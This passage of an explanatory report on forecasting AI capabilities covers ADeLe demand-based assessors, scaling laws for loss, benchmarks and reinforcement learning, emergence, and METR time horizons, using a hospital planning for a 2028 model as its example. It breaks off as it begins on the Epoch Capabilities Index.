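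In the invented car example, a forecaster who knows only whether each road is straight or winding gets an AUROC of 0.85 on the even mix. That is much better than 0.5, but the forecaster still can't tell which 30% of the winding journeys will succeed.

ADeLe reached about the same level on familiar tasks. The table compares it with an assessor that used embeddings (numerical summaries of each question's words) and with a LLaMA language model trained to predict success from the full text. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

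| Questions in the test | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Trained LLaMA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Tasks absent from training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks absent from training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The demand ratings lost little predictive power on new tasks, but they lost over a quarter of their advantage over guessing on new benchmarks. The competing methods lost more, and the embeddings ended up slightly worse than guessing. The drop varied by model. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks, but for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. This is discouraging for current forecasts because such reasoning models have replaced the older kind at the frontier.

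Calibration worsened much less. The average gap between forecast and observed success rates grew from 1.1 points on familiar tasks to 2.2 on new tasks and 3.7 on new benchmarks. The error in the overall average can't exceed this gap, so the assessors could still estimate well how many questions a model would get right, even though they had become noticeably worse at predicting which ones.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that discrimination drops on new tasks mainly because their data are limited. Their 20 benchmarks leave out many combinations of demands and contain few questions that are hard for the best models. They expect a broader set of benchmarks to raise discrimination on new tasks to the level seen on familiar ones, but they have not tested this.

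The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft, one of the organisations involved, reports in its summary *ADeLe* that the forecasts were about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the 2025 preprint, the AUROC for these two models on familiar tasks was 0.88 and 0.87, so the 88% may be an AUROC and not the share of correct forecasts. Microsoft also reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test labelled "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the tests demand such different things.

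### What a forecast for an unbuilt system would need

The tasks in these trials were new to the assessors, but each assessor had learned from thousands of answers by the model it was judging. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a later paper that builds on ADeLe, also describes running the target model on the questions first, then relating its successes and failures to the questions' demands. Both methods need answers from the target model, so neither can be used on a model that has not been trained yet.

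A forecaster would first have to predict the new model's 18 abilities from its planned size and training. The 15 models provide some evidence for this. Knowledge depended mostly on size, while training models to reason in steps improved logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, the understanding of other people. The largest LLaMA model was only marginally better than the second largest. So the hospital would need to know how large the 2028 model will be and how the developer will train it, and the developer may not have decided yet.

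The assessor would also need a description of the system as an input. The assessor for the four versions of GPT-3 already included model size and architecture. To check whether such an assessor works for new systems, researchers would have to train it only on older models and test it on models released later, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos did for averages.

Describing the future cases may be easier. Pharmacists could write realistic prescriptions for a drug still in trials, and a language model could rate their demands today, since the ratings don't depend on the system under test. The hospital would still have to guess how common each kind of prescription will be. If future models and tasks go well beyond level 5, the scales will need new levels.

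Any error in the predicted abilities would matter most for borderline cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a single ability a and a single demand d determine the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(a − d)))

If the forecaster predicts an ability of 4 and the true value is 4.5, her forecast for a question of demand 4 is 50% when it should be 73%. For a question of demand 1, her forecast is 99.8% when it should be 99.9%. An instance-level forecast for an unbuilt system could therefore be useful for cases far below or far above the model's expected limit long before it is useful for cases near that limit. But real models are less regular than this curve. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that a model may solve very hard college-level mathematics and still make mistakes in basic arithmetic.

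### How well people anticipate AI errors

Without an assessor, the forecaster is usually the person using the system. A 2024 *Nature* study of GPT and LLaMA models found that human ratings of difficulty predicted well where the models failed. But people made poor use of this knowledge when they had to spot and reject wrong answers, as Zhou and colleagues recount in *Predictable artificial intelligence*.

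The same review describes two online experiments and a trial with a chatbot for parents, all run by Dreyfuss and Raux. Participants judged the AI as they would judge a person. One mistake on a question they found easy made them distrust it, and one success on a hard question made them trust it too much, although neither was good evidence of what else it could do. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time, while a calibrated predictor did better, at 0.15. Many participants then gave the AI all of the tasks or none, when giving it only some would have worked better. Similarly, a pharmacist who sees the model catch an obscure drug interaction might stop checking its simple sums.

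An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found a related habit in its participants, who expected an AI agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This assumption is fairly reasonable for predicting benchmark averages, since scores move closely together across the 84 models that Zeng and Papailiopoulos studied, but it is a poor guide to the strengths and weaknesses of an individual agent.

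Part of the difficulty seems specific to AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices of other people much more accurately than those of generative AI. They projected their own preferences onto both to a similar degree, so projection alone doesn't explain the gap. Mistakes with images may be easier to predict. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites experiments in which people could often predict when and how software would misclassify a picture, because darkness, blur and distance also make pictures hard for people to see, but it also cites mistakes that nobody expected. People can therefore predict some failures, but a hospital shouldn't rely on its staff to know by instinct where a new model fails.

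### When an average is the harder target

For a fixed set of cases, the average can never be harder to forecast in terms of squared error. Whatever probabilities fᵢ a forecaster gives the cases, she can average them into a forecast of the score, and for outcomes oᵢ it is always true that

(mean of (fᵢ − oᵢ))² ≤ mean of (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

The left side is the squared error of the averaged forecast, and the right side is the Brier score on single cases. An average can be harder to forecast than a single case when the two involve different tasks. For example, a leading model of 2028 will almost certainly add two three-digit numbers correctly, but its average score on a set of unsolved research problems is very hard to predict.

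How easy an outcome is to forecast depends on its level of detail as well as the number of cases. Whether a car arrives safely is easier to forecast than each of its movements, partly because a car that misses a turning can take the next one and still arrive. A forecaster can make her task easier by choosing a coarse outcome, but she might go too far and choose one that is predictable but irrelevant, such as whether the hospital's model returns an answer within two seconds.

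Behaviour can also be easier to predict than the outcome. Zhou and colleagues imagine a program that sends every customer complaint to the same one of five departments, so anyone can predict what it will do. If 15% of complaints belong in that department, a forecaster who always predicts failure will be right 85% of the time, but she would have to sort the complaints herself to pick out the successes.

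Averages can also jump. Suppose every task in a benchmark has 1,000 steps and one mistake spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes almost none of the tasks. At 99.9% it completes 37%, and at 99.99% it completes 90%. Averaging doesn't smooth out the jump, because all the tasks become easier at once. A forecaster who saw only the near-zero scores of weaker models would have no trend to extend, a situation researchers call emergence.

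## From training compute to benchmark scores

A developer can rarely afford to repeat its largest training run, so its researchers try to estimate the result beforehand. They train much smaller models, fit a formula to the results and extend it to the planned size. They usually do this first for text prediction and then for test scores. The hospital's supplier could begin this work today, long before it trains the model for 2028.

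### From compute to loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39. Perplexity, which some developers have proposed as a measure for limits on AI, equals exp(loss). This model's perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

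The most widely used scaling law for loss is

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constants a and α describe how loss falls as the model grows, and b and β describe how it falls with more training text. The constant e is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text, because nobody can predict every next word. Researchers estimate all five constants from the small runs.

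Compute comes in through N and D, since training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. For a fixed C, a larger model has to make do with less text. Loss is lowest where a 1% increase in N would help exactly as much as the matching cut in D would hurt. With that split,

L − e ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

If α and β are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, and halving the reducible part of the loss takes ten times the parameters and ten times the text, or 100 times the compute. Returns diminish steeply, but they follow a regular pattern, which is all a forecaster needs.

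Forecasts of loss have been very accurate. The Marin project, which develops language models in the open, published a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, before training it. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of a smaller model in the series, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the training run. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reanalyses 245 older training runs. A power law fitted to models of up to 4 billion parameters predicted the loss of larger ones with an average error of 1.34%, and a more flexible formula reduced this to 0.79%. The method also works outside language. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) forecast the loss of models for particle-collision data before training them with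 over 100 times more compute than the models in the fit. The forecasts were accurate to within 1%.

These percentages make the predictions look slightly more accurate than they are. If a model's loss is 2.0 and e is 1.7, an error of 1% is 0.02, which is about 7% of the 0.3 that training can change.

Predictions from small training runs also depend on how carefully those runs are set up and analyzed. The two most influential early studies disagreed about how to divide compute between parameters and training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than text, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed the earlier advice trained their models on too little text. Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as which parameters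 to count and how to adjust the training settings.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much those settings matter. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models of up to 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations a law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models were more sensitive to the settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Researchers who try too few combinations will therefore tend to underestimate how well small models can perform, which can exaggerate the gains from scale.

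Even a well-tuned law becomes unreliable far from its data. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of e varied widely. In a comparison of two model designs, the design that did worse in the tests would overtake the other at some untested size if each had its own e, but would stay behind if they shared the same e. The small runs did not provide enough evidence to tell which assumption was right.

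### From loss to task scores

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a misplaced decimal point in a dose and a misplaced comma in a recipe each count as one token. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that models with nearly identical loss can perform very differently on tasks.

Loss predicts benchmark scores much more reliably when the training data stay the same. Models with equal loss then have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. A developer can therefore use loss to choose between two designs without knowing what scores either will get. This doesn't work when the data change, and developers change their data often.

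OpenAI made an early public forecast of task performance for GPT-4, released in 2023. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fitted a power law to the results of smaller models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and extrapolated from runs that used 1,000 times less compute. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% is as large as one from 10% to 100%, so a trend is visible even in the results of weak models. The average changed smoothly, but on some individual problems a larger model did worse than a smaller one.

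*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast Llama 3's benchmark accuracy in two steps. Meta first fitted a straight line relating training compute to the log-probability that models gave to the benchmark's correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that log-probability to accuracy. Its small models covered only the lower part of the curve, so it added older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute in training. The Llama 2 models were trained on a different mix of data and used a different tokenizer, so the forecast depended on the curve being the same for both generations.

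Errors can grow between the steps. Take the curve

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

where L₀ is the loss at which a model gets half the answers right and k sets the steepness. With k = 10, a model forecast to land exactly at L₀ should score 50%. If its loss comes out just 0.02 higher, it scores 45%. The same slip would hardly matter for a task on which the model is almost always right or almost always wrong.

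### How steady progress can look sudden

The kind of jump seen in the 1,000-step tasks can also occur with short answers. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, all of which must be correct, and a model gets each token right independently and with the same probability.

| Accuracy per token | Correct tokens out of 20, on average | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
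| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

The middle column rises steadily and then levels off, while the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, the model in the top row has a 92% chance of scoring zero, the same score as a model that has learned nothing.

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about emergence, a phenomenon Wei and colleagues drew attention to in 2022. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If the scorer gives credit for each correct token, or measures the probability of the right answer, scores often improve gradually instead. The Delphi models fit this account. Below about 10²¹ FLOPs, their accuracy stays near chance while the probability of the right answer improves smoothly.

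Better scoring does not remove every jump, however. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues on breakthroughs that remain "stubbornly emergent" under other metrics. Krajewski and colleagues cite Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a threshold. So a scoring rule can make smooth progress look like a jump, but that does not show that all underlying progress is smooth.

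It can be difficult to convert a smoother measure back into the outcome people care about. A hospital, for example, needs the whole answer to be correct, because one wrong token can make a dose ten times too high. If answers are 20 tokens long and average accuracy per token is 0.95, the share of correct answers could be zero, if every answer contains exactly one wrong token, or 95%, if all the errors fall in the same 5% of answers. The table's figure of 36% assumes that errors are independent.

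Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% answers correctly if the other three get 20% each, but wrongly if one of them gets 45%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability that models give to wrong options as the reason such scores are hard to predict. A forecaster has to know how the probabilities of both the right and wrong options will change as models grow.

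### Giving small models a hint

A newer method gets a trend from small models by making the test easier for them. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives a model part of a worked solution, and the hint level H sets how much it sees. In one version the model sees the beginning of the solution, and in another it sees the solution with a random share of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. At H = 0 the model takes the ordinary test.

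Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, and a bigger hint worked much like a bigger model. In its simplest form the fitted law is

accuracy = σ(β₁ log₁₀C + β₂H + β₃), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The full version adds a floor and an upper limit. If β₂ were four times β₁, raising H by 0.5 would help as much as using 100 times the compute. The researchers fit the law to small models at all hint levels, then put in the large model's compute and set H to zero.

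On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the unaided Delphi models' scores were indistinguishable from noise until 10²² FLOPs. When the models were shown half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scored above 7%. Using the version with a stronger model, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs and forecast the score of a model with 1,000 times more compute. That model scored 25.9%, within 3 points of the forecast. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

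This is good evidence that some apparently sudden gains are predictable. But the main comparison leaves out cases in which even the largest model scored zero, and a forecaster would not know beforehand that hers was such a case. How often the method would predict a gain that never arrives is a separate question. The forecaster also needs either worked solutions or a model that can already do the task. Pharmacists could write solutions for prescription checks, but nobody can write them for an unsolved research problem.

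### Why studies disagree about how many tasks are predictable

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues that had reported reliable scaling. On 18 of the tasks (39%), performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to extrapolate or showed no trend.

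On some tasks, models can get worse as they scale up. In one called hindsight neglect, the model has to say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In all the worked examples in the prompt, bets with good odds won and bets with bad odds lost. The question then describes a good bet that lost, or a bad one that won. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model may choose the wrong answer more consistently when a distracting option looks more probable than the correct one.

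Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that details of the set-up could change or reverse a trend. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. When they measured loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code instead, even though the models and their answers were the same.

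Two research groups could even find differently shaped curves for the same task. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a regular curve in another, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, but it did show one in a study with a wider range.

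Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, reached a much more cheerful conclusion. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and skipped the loss stage altogether. For models with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they related accuracy Q directly to compute C:

−ln Q = A/C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. If a model scores 50% and α is 0.2, using 6.7 times the compute lowers −ln Q from 0.69 to 0.47 and raises the score to 62%. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale accuracy so that random guessing scores zero.

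The law, fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The error averaged 2.0 points across 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K. These direct forecasts were also more accurate than those of a two-stage version, in which the errors from each stage add up.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Krajewski and colleagues held the architecture, the data and the ratio of tokens to parameters constant when they fitted this law. Lourie, Hu and Cho used results from models that other people had trained on various collections of text. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their law only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, which leaves out the flat stretch before a jump. Their formula allows an S-shaped rise, which Lourie, Hu and Cho counted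 as irregular. They also extrapolated only modestly beyond their data, by a factor of 6.7.

A developer who repeats a stable training recipe at a somewhat larger size can therefore expect forecasts like Apple's, at least for tasks where its small models already beat guessing. An outsider comparing models from different companies is closer to the situation that Lourie, Hu and Cho describe. The hospital's supplier will probably change its recipe several times before 2028, and any forecast it makes today will become less reliable with each change.

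A benchmark score can also rise smoothly while performance on different groups within the test improves at different rates. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models to track how the gaps between test groups change with scale. The hospital would therefore fit one curve to prescriptions for adults and another to those for infants.

### Learning the curve from other training runs

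All of these methods need someone to choose a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast scores instead. It learned from 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 sets of training data, with scores on 66 tasks recorded throughout. For a new run, it takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to 256,000 individual tokens, then predicts the scores for the remaining 80%.

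The token probabilities help because the average loss discards information. Two models can have the same loss when one gives moderate probability to every correct token and the other gives high probability to most and very low probability to a few. The network's average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for the usual S-shaped law, even though Hu and colleagues gave that law the true future loss. The network's 80% prediction intervals contained 77.6% of the results, so its uncertainty estimates were fairly reliable.

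The older formulas' errors were around four times as large on model families with different data, sizes and architectures as on new runs of familiar models. The network performed better, but, like the assessors, it needs results from the model it is forecasting. It can therefore help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run early, but not the hospital in 2026.

### What a model can reach after further training

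After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it further before people use it, to follow instructions, reason through problems or work in a particular field. This stage, called post-training, can change benchmark scores a great deal even when the compute used for the original training stays the same.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what score a model can reach with a given amount of original training compute. They collected about 5,000 existing results and over 2,000 new ones for models from 2022 to 2026, and fitted an S-shaped boundary meant to lie above 98% of models' scores at each level of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

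To test whether such boundaries last, they fitted one to models from each period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was mathematics, where newer models kept exceeding the old boundary. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score in mathematics rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%.

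The two-point figure measures how many models fell below the boundary, not how far their scores were from it. It is also a weak check against optimism, because a boundary drawn at 100% on every benchmark would have all models below it and an error of exactly two points. If the error is in the other direction, two points means that 4% of models beat the boundary when only 2% should have. Zhang and colleagues also used a score that penalizes a boundary for being too high. By that measure, theirs beat a flat line that ignores compute, though not by a huge margin (0.0049 against 0.0062, where lower is better).

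The main test across periods used only levels of training compute that appeared in both periods, to avoid extrapolation. It therefore tested whether the boundary would hold for later models trained with similar compute, not for models trained with more. In a separate check on 2,400 models missing from the original data, the old boundary mostly stayed above the best scores, again with mathematics as the main exception. A hospital buying a model can use such a boundary to judge whether a supplier's promise is plausible, but the boundary describes roughly the best 2% of models and does not predict how well the particular model it buys will score.

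### Forecasting gains from reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Here researchers forecast the later part of a run from its earlier part. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use the curve

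R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, R₀ is the share it solves at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is.

With a stable training recipe, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours and closely predicted the score at 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours extrapolated well to 45,000. Both tests used mathematics problems held back from the training data, so the test problems resembled the training problems. Scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose steadily.

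Different recipes had different ceilings, and the recipe that led early did not always finish ahead. Suppose B = 1 for two recipes. Recipe X can gain at most 20 points and reaches half of that at 10,000 hours, while recipe Y can gain at most 40 points and reaches half of that at 30,000. After 5,000 hours, X has gained 6.7 points and Y only 5.7. They are level at 10,000 hours, and by 100,000 Y has gained 31 points and X 18. A seemingly minor change, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, raised the estimated ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61.

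Forecasts are still reliable only over a short range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that extrapolation worked well up to twice the compute for mathematics and for average scores, but results for coding and planning varied more. The Delphi loss forecast covered a much larger, 300-fold step. Most runs also stop well before the curve flattens, so they give forecasters little evidence about the ceiling.

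A model's text-prediction loss after its initial training helps predict its later benchmark scores. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with lower loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. The correlation was stronger with more reinforcement learning and weaker for scores measured before it. Loss may therefore be a better guide to how well a model can perform after further training than to how it performs straight after its initial training. The paper compared models at fixed amounts of reinforcement learning, so a forecaster still has to know how much the developer will use.

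### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A finished model can also do better with more computing power per question, for example by reasoning for longer. Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on reasoning during training from about 12,000 tokens to about 33,000, and their curves still predicted the rest of the run. This supports forecasts for a chosen length of reasoning, but it doesn't give a general formula for how much a finished model would gain from reasoning twice as long.

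Another way is to let the model try several times. Programmers often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to cover it:

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ ln C ln k

In this version α and β are normally negative, so more compute and more attempts both raise Q. The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts depend on training compute, and in their data extra attempts helped more when training compute was larger. They fitted the law to smaller models with up to 32 attempts on HumanEval. The average error was 2.8 points on the held-out runs and numbers of attempts.

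The gain from repeated attempts depends on how the success rate varies between problems. If a model has a 10% chance on every problem, ten independent attempts solve 65% of them. If it has a 20% chance on half the problems and none on the other half, its average success rate on one attempt is also 10%, but ten attempts solve only 45%.

Relying on pass@k also requires a way to pick out the correct attempt. Tests can often do this for programs, but the hospital has no answer key for prescriptions. It could run ten checks on each prescription and flag any that fails at least one. If each check wrongly fails 5% of safe prescriptions, independently of the others, the pharmacists would have to review about 40% of the safe ones.

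## From past trends to the systems of later years

Forecasters need to know the size of the planned model to use a scaling law, and the hospital's supplier may not settle that for another year. Without such details, they often plot the performance of the best systems of past years against their release dates, draw a line through the points and read off the value for the end of 2028. The date stands in for every cause of progress, including more compute, better training methods and more money. Forecasters do not have to work out how much each cause contributed, but the forecast holds only if the combined effect continues at the same pace.

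Ordinary benchmarks are a poor basis for such a line. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. By then the best models get nearly everything right, so scores can't rise much further. Tests hard enough for much later models mostly don't exist yet, as *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out, so there are no scores to extrapolate. Two measures avoid this problem by placing models from many years on one scale.

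### Measuring AI by the length of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard the task is, not how long the model works, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times its tasks by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to complete them as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates instead. The contractors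 are new to each project, so a regular employee might do a "two-hour" task in less time.

METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and checks suspicious successes for cheating. (In the original study there were around eight runs, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.) For each model, it fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

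Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.86, the model should complete about 64% of one-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon is an average, so it doesn't show how results differ between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

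### How fast the horizon has grown

According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at the frontier with a horizon of about 50 minutes. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information's coverage, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

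Estimates of the growth rate have changed a good deal. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the original figure, a doubling every seven months since 2019, and mentions a possible speed-up to four months in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more tasks, puts the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024. The latest figure Faisal reports is 3.6 months. These differences matter a lot by 2028. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and projects it 25 months ahead, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

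| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 475 hours, or 12 working weeks |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 4,900 hours, or 2.5 working years |
| 89 days | 17 times | 15,000 hours, or 7.5 working years |

The growth rate is still more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how long they take to double.

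An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled contractors, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

### Too few long tasks

To find a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it keeps running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Only 14 tasks took one to four hours, the range that contained the horizons of the best models of 2025. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the subjects of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar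 material, perhaps without meaning to.

The January 2026 revision had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or longer. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but their lengths are estimates. Timing people on such tasks would be slow and expensive, since one attempt could take a month and still fail.

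The update also included tests on work that needs more judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software tasks, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. According to METR, other fields show similar exponential growth from different starting points. The trend is useful to a software company, but the hospital would first need a horizon for checking prescriptions, which nobody has measured.

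### What a 16-hour horizon could mean at 99%

The hospital can't rely on a check that works half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reports that GPT-5's was 25 minutes, between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its 80% horizon is exactly one fifth of that, and the logistic curve keeps its shape at every task length. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon, so quadrupling the odds requires tasks one fifth as long. At the 99% horizon, the odds are 99 to 1. Since ln 99 / ln 4 = 3.31, the 99% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 5^3.31, or about 207.

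| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 99% | 4.6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 19 seconds |

Current data give some support to the ratio of one fifth, though the GPT-5 figures come from a single model. The shape of the curve is more doubtful. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data from 26 models on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line to relate difficulty to log time. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes, and the relation was close to straight elsewhere. The 4.6-minute estimate lies in the flat part, so a model that reaches 99% there might reach nearly 99% on half-hour tasks too, while one that falls just short might also fall short on two-minute tasks.

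Errors in the human times can also distort the ratio, because they make success seem to fall off more gradually with task length than it does. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that a correction might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raise the 80% horizons by about 20%, with wide uncertainty in both. In this example, those corrections give a 50% horizon of 11.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.84 hours, and the 99% horizon rises from 4.6 to 19 minutes.

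METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty answer key, even a perfect model scores only 99%. The table therefore illustrates how much shorter tasks can have to be for a model to complete them more reliably, but it doesn't give the hospital a measurement.

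### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, takes a different approach with its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It merges the results of many benchmarks into one number per model, using a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different examinations. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

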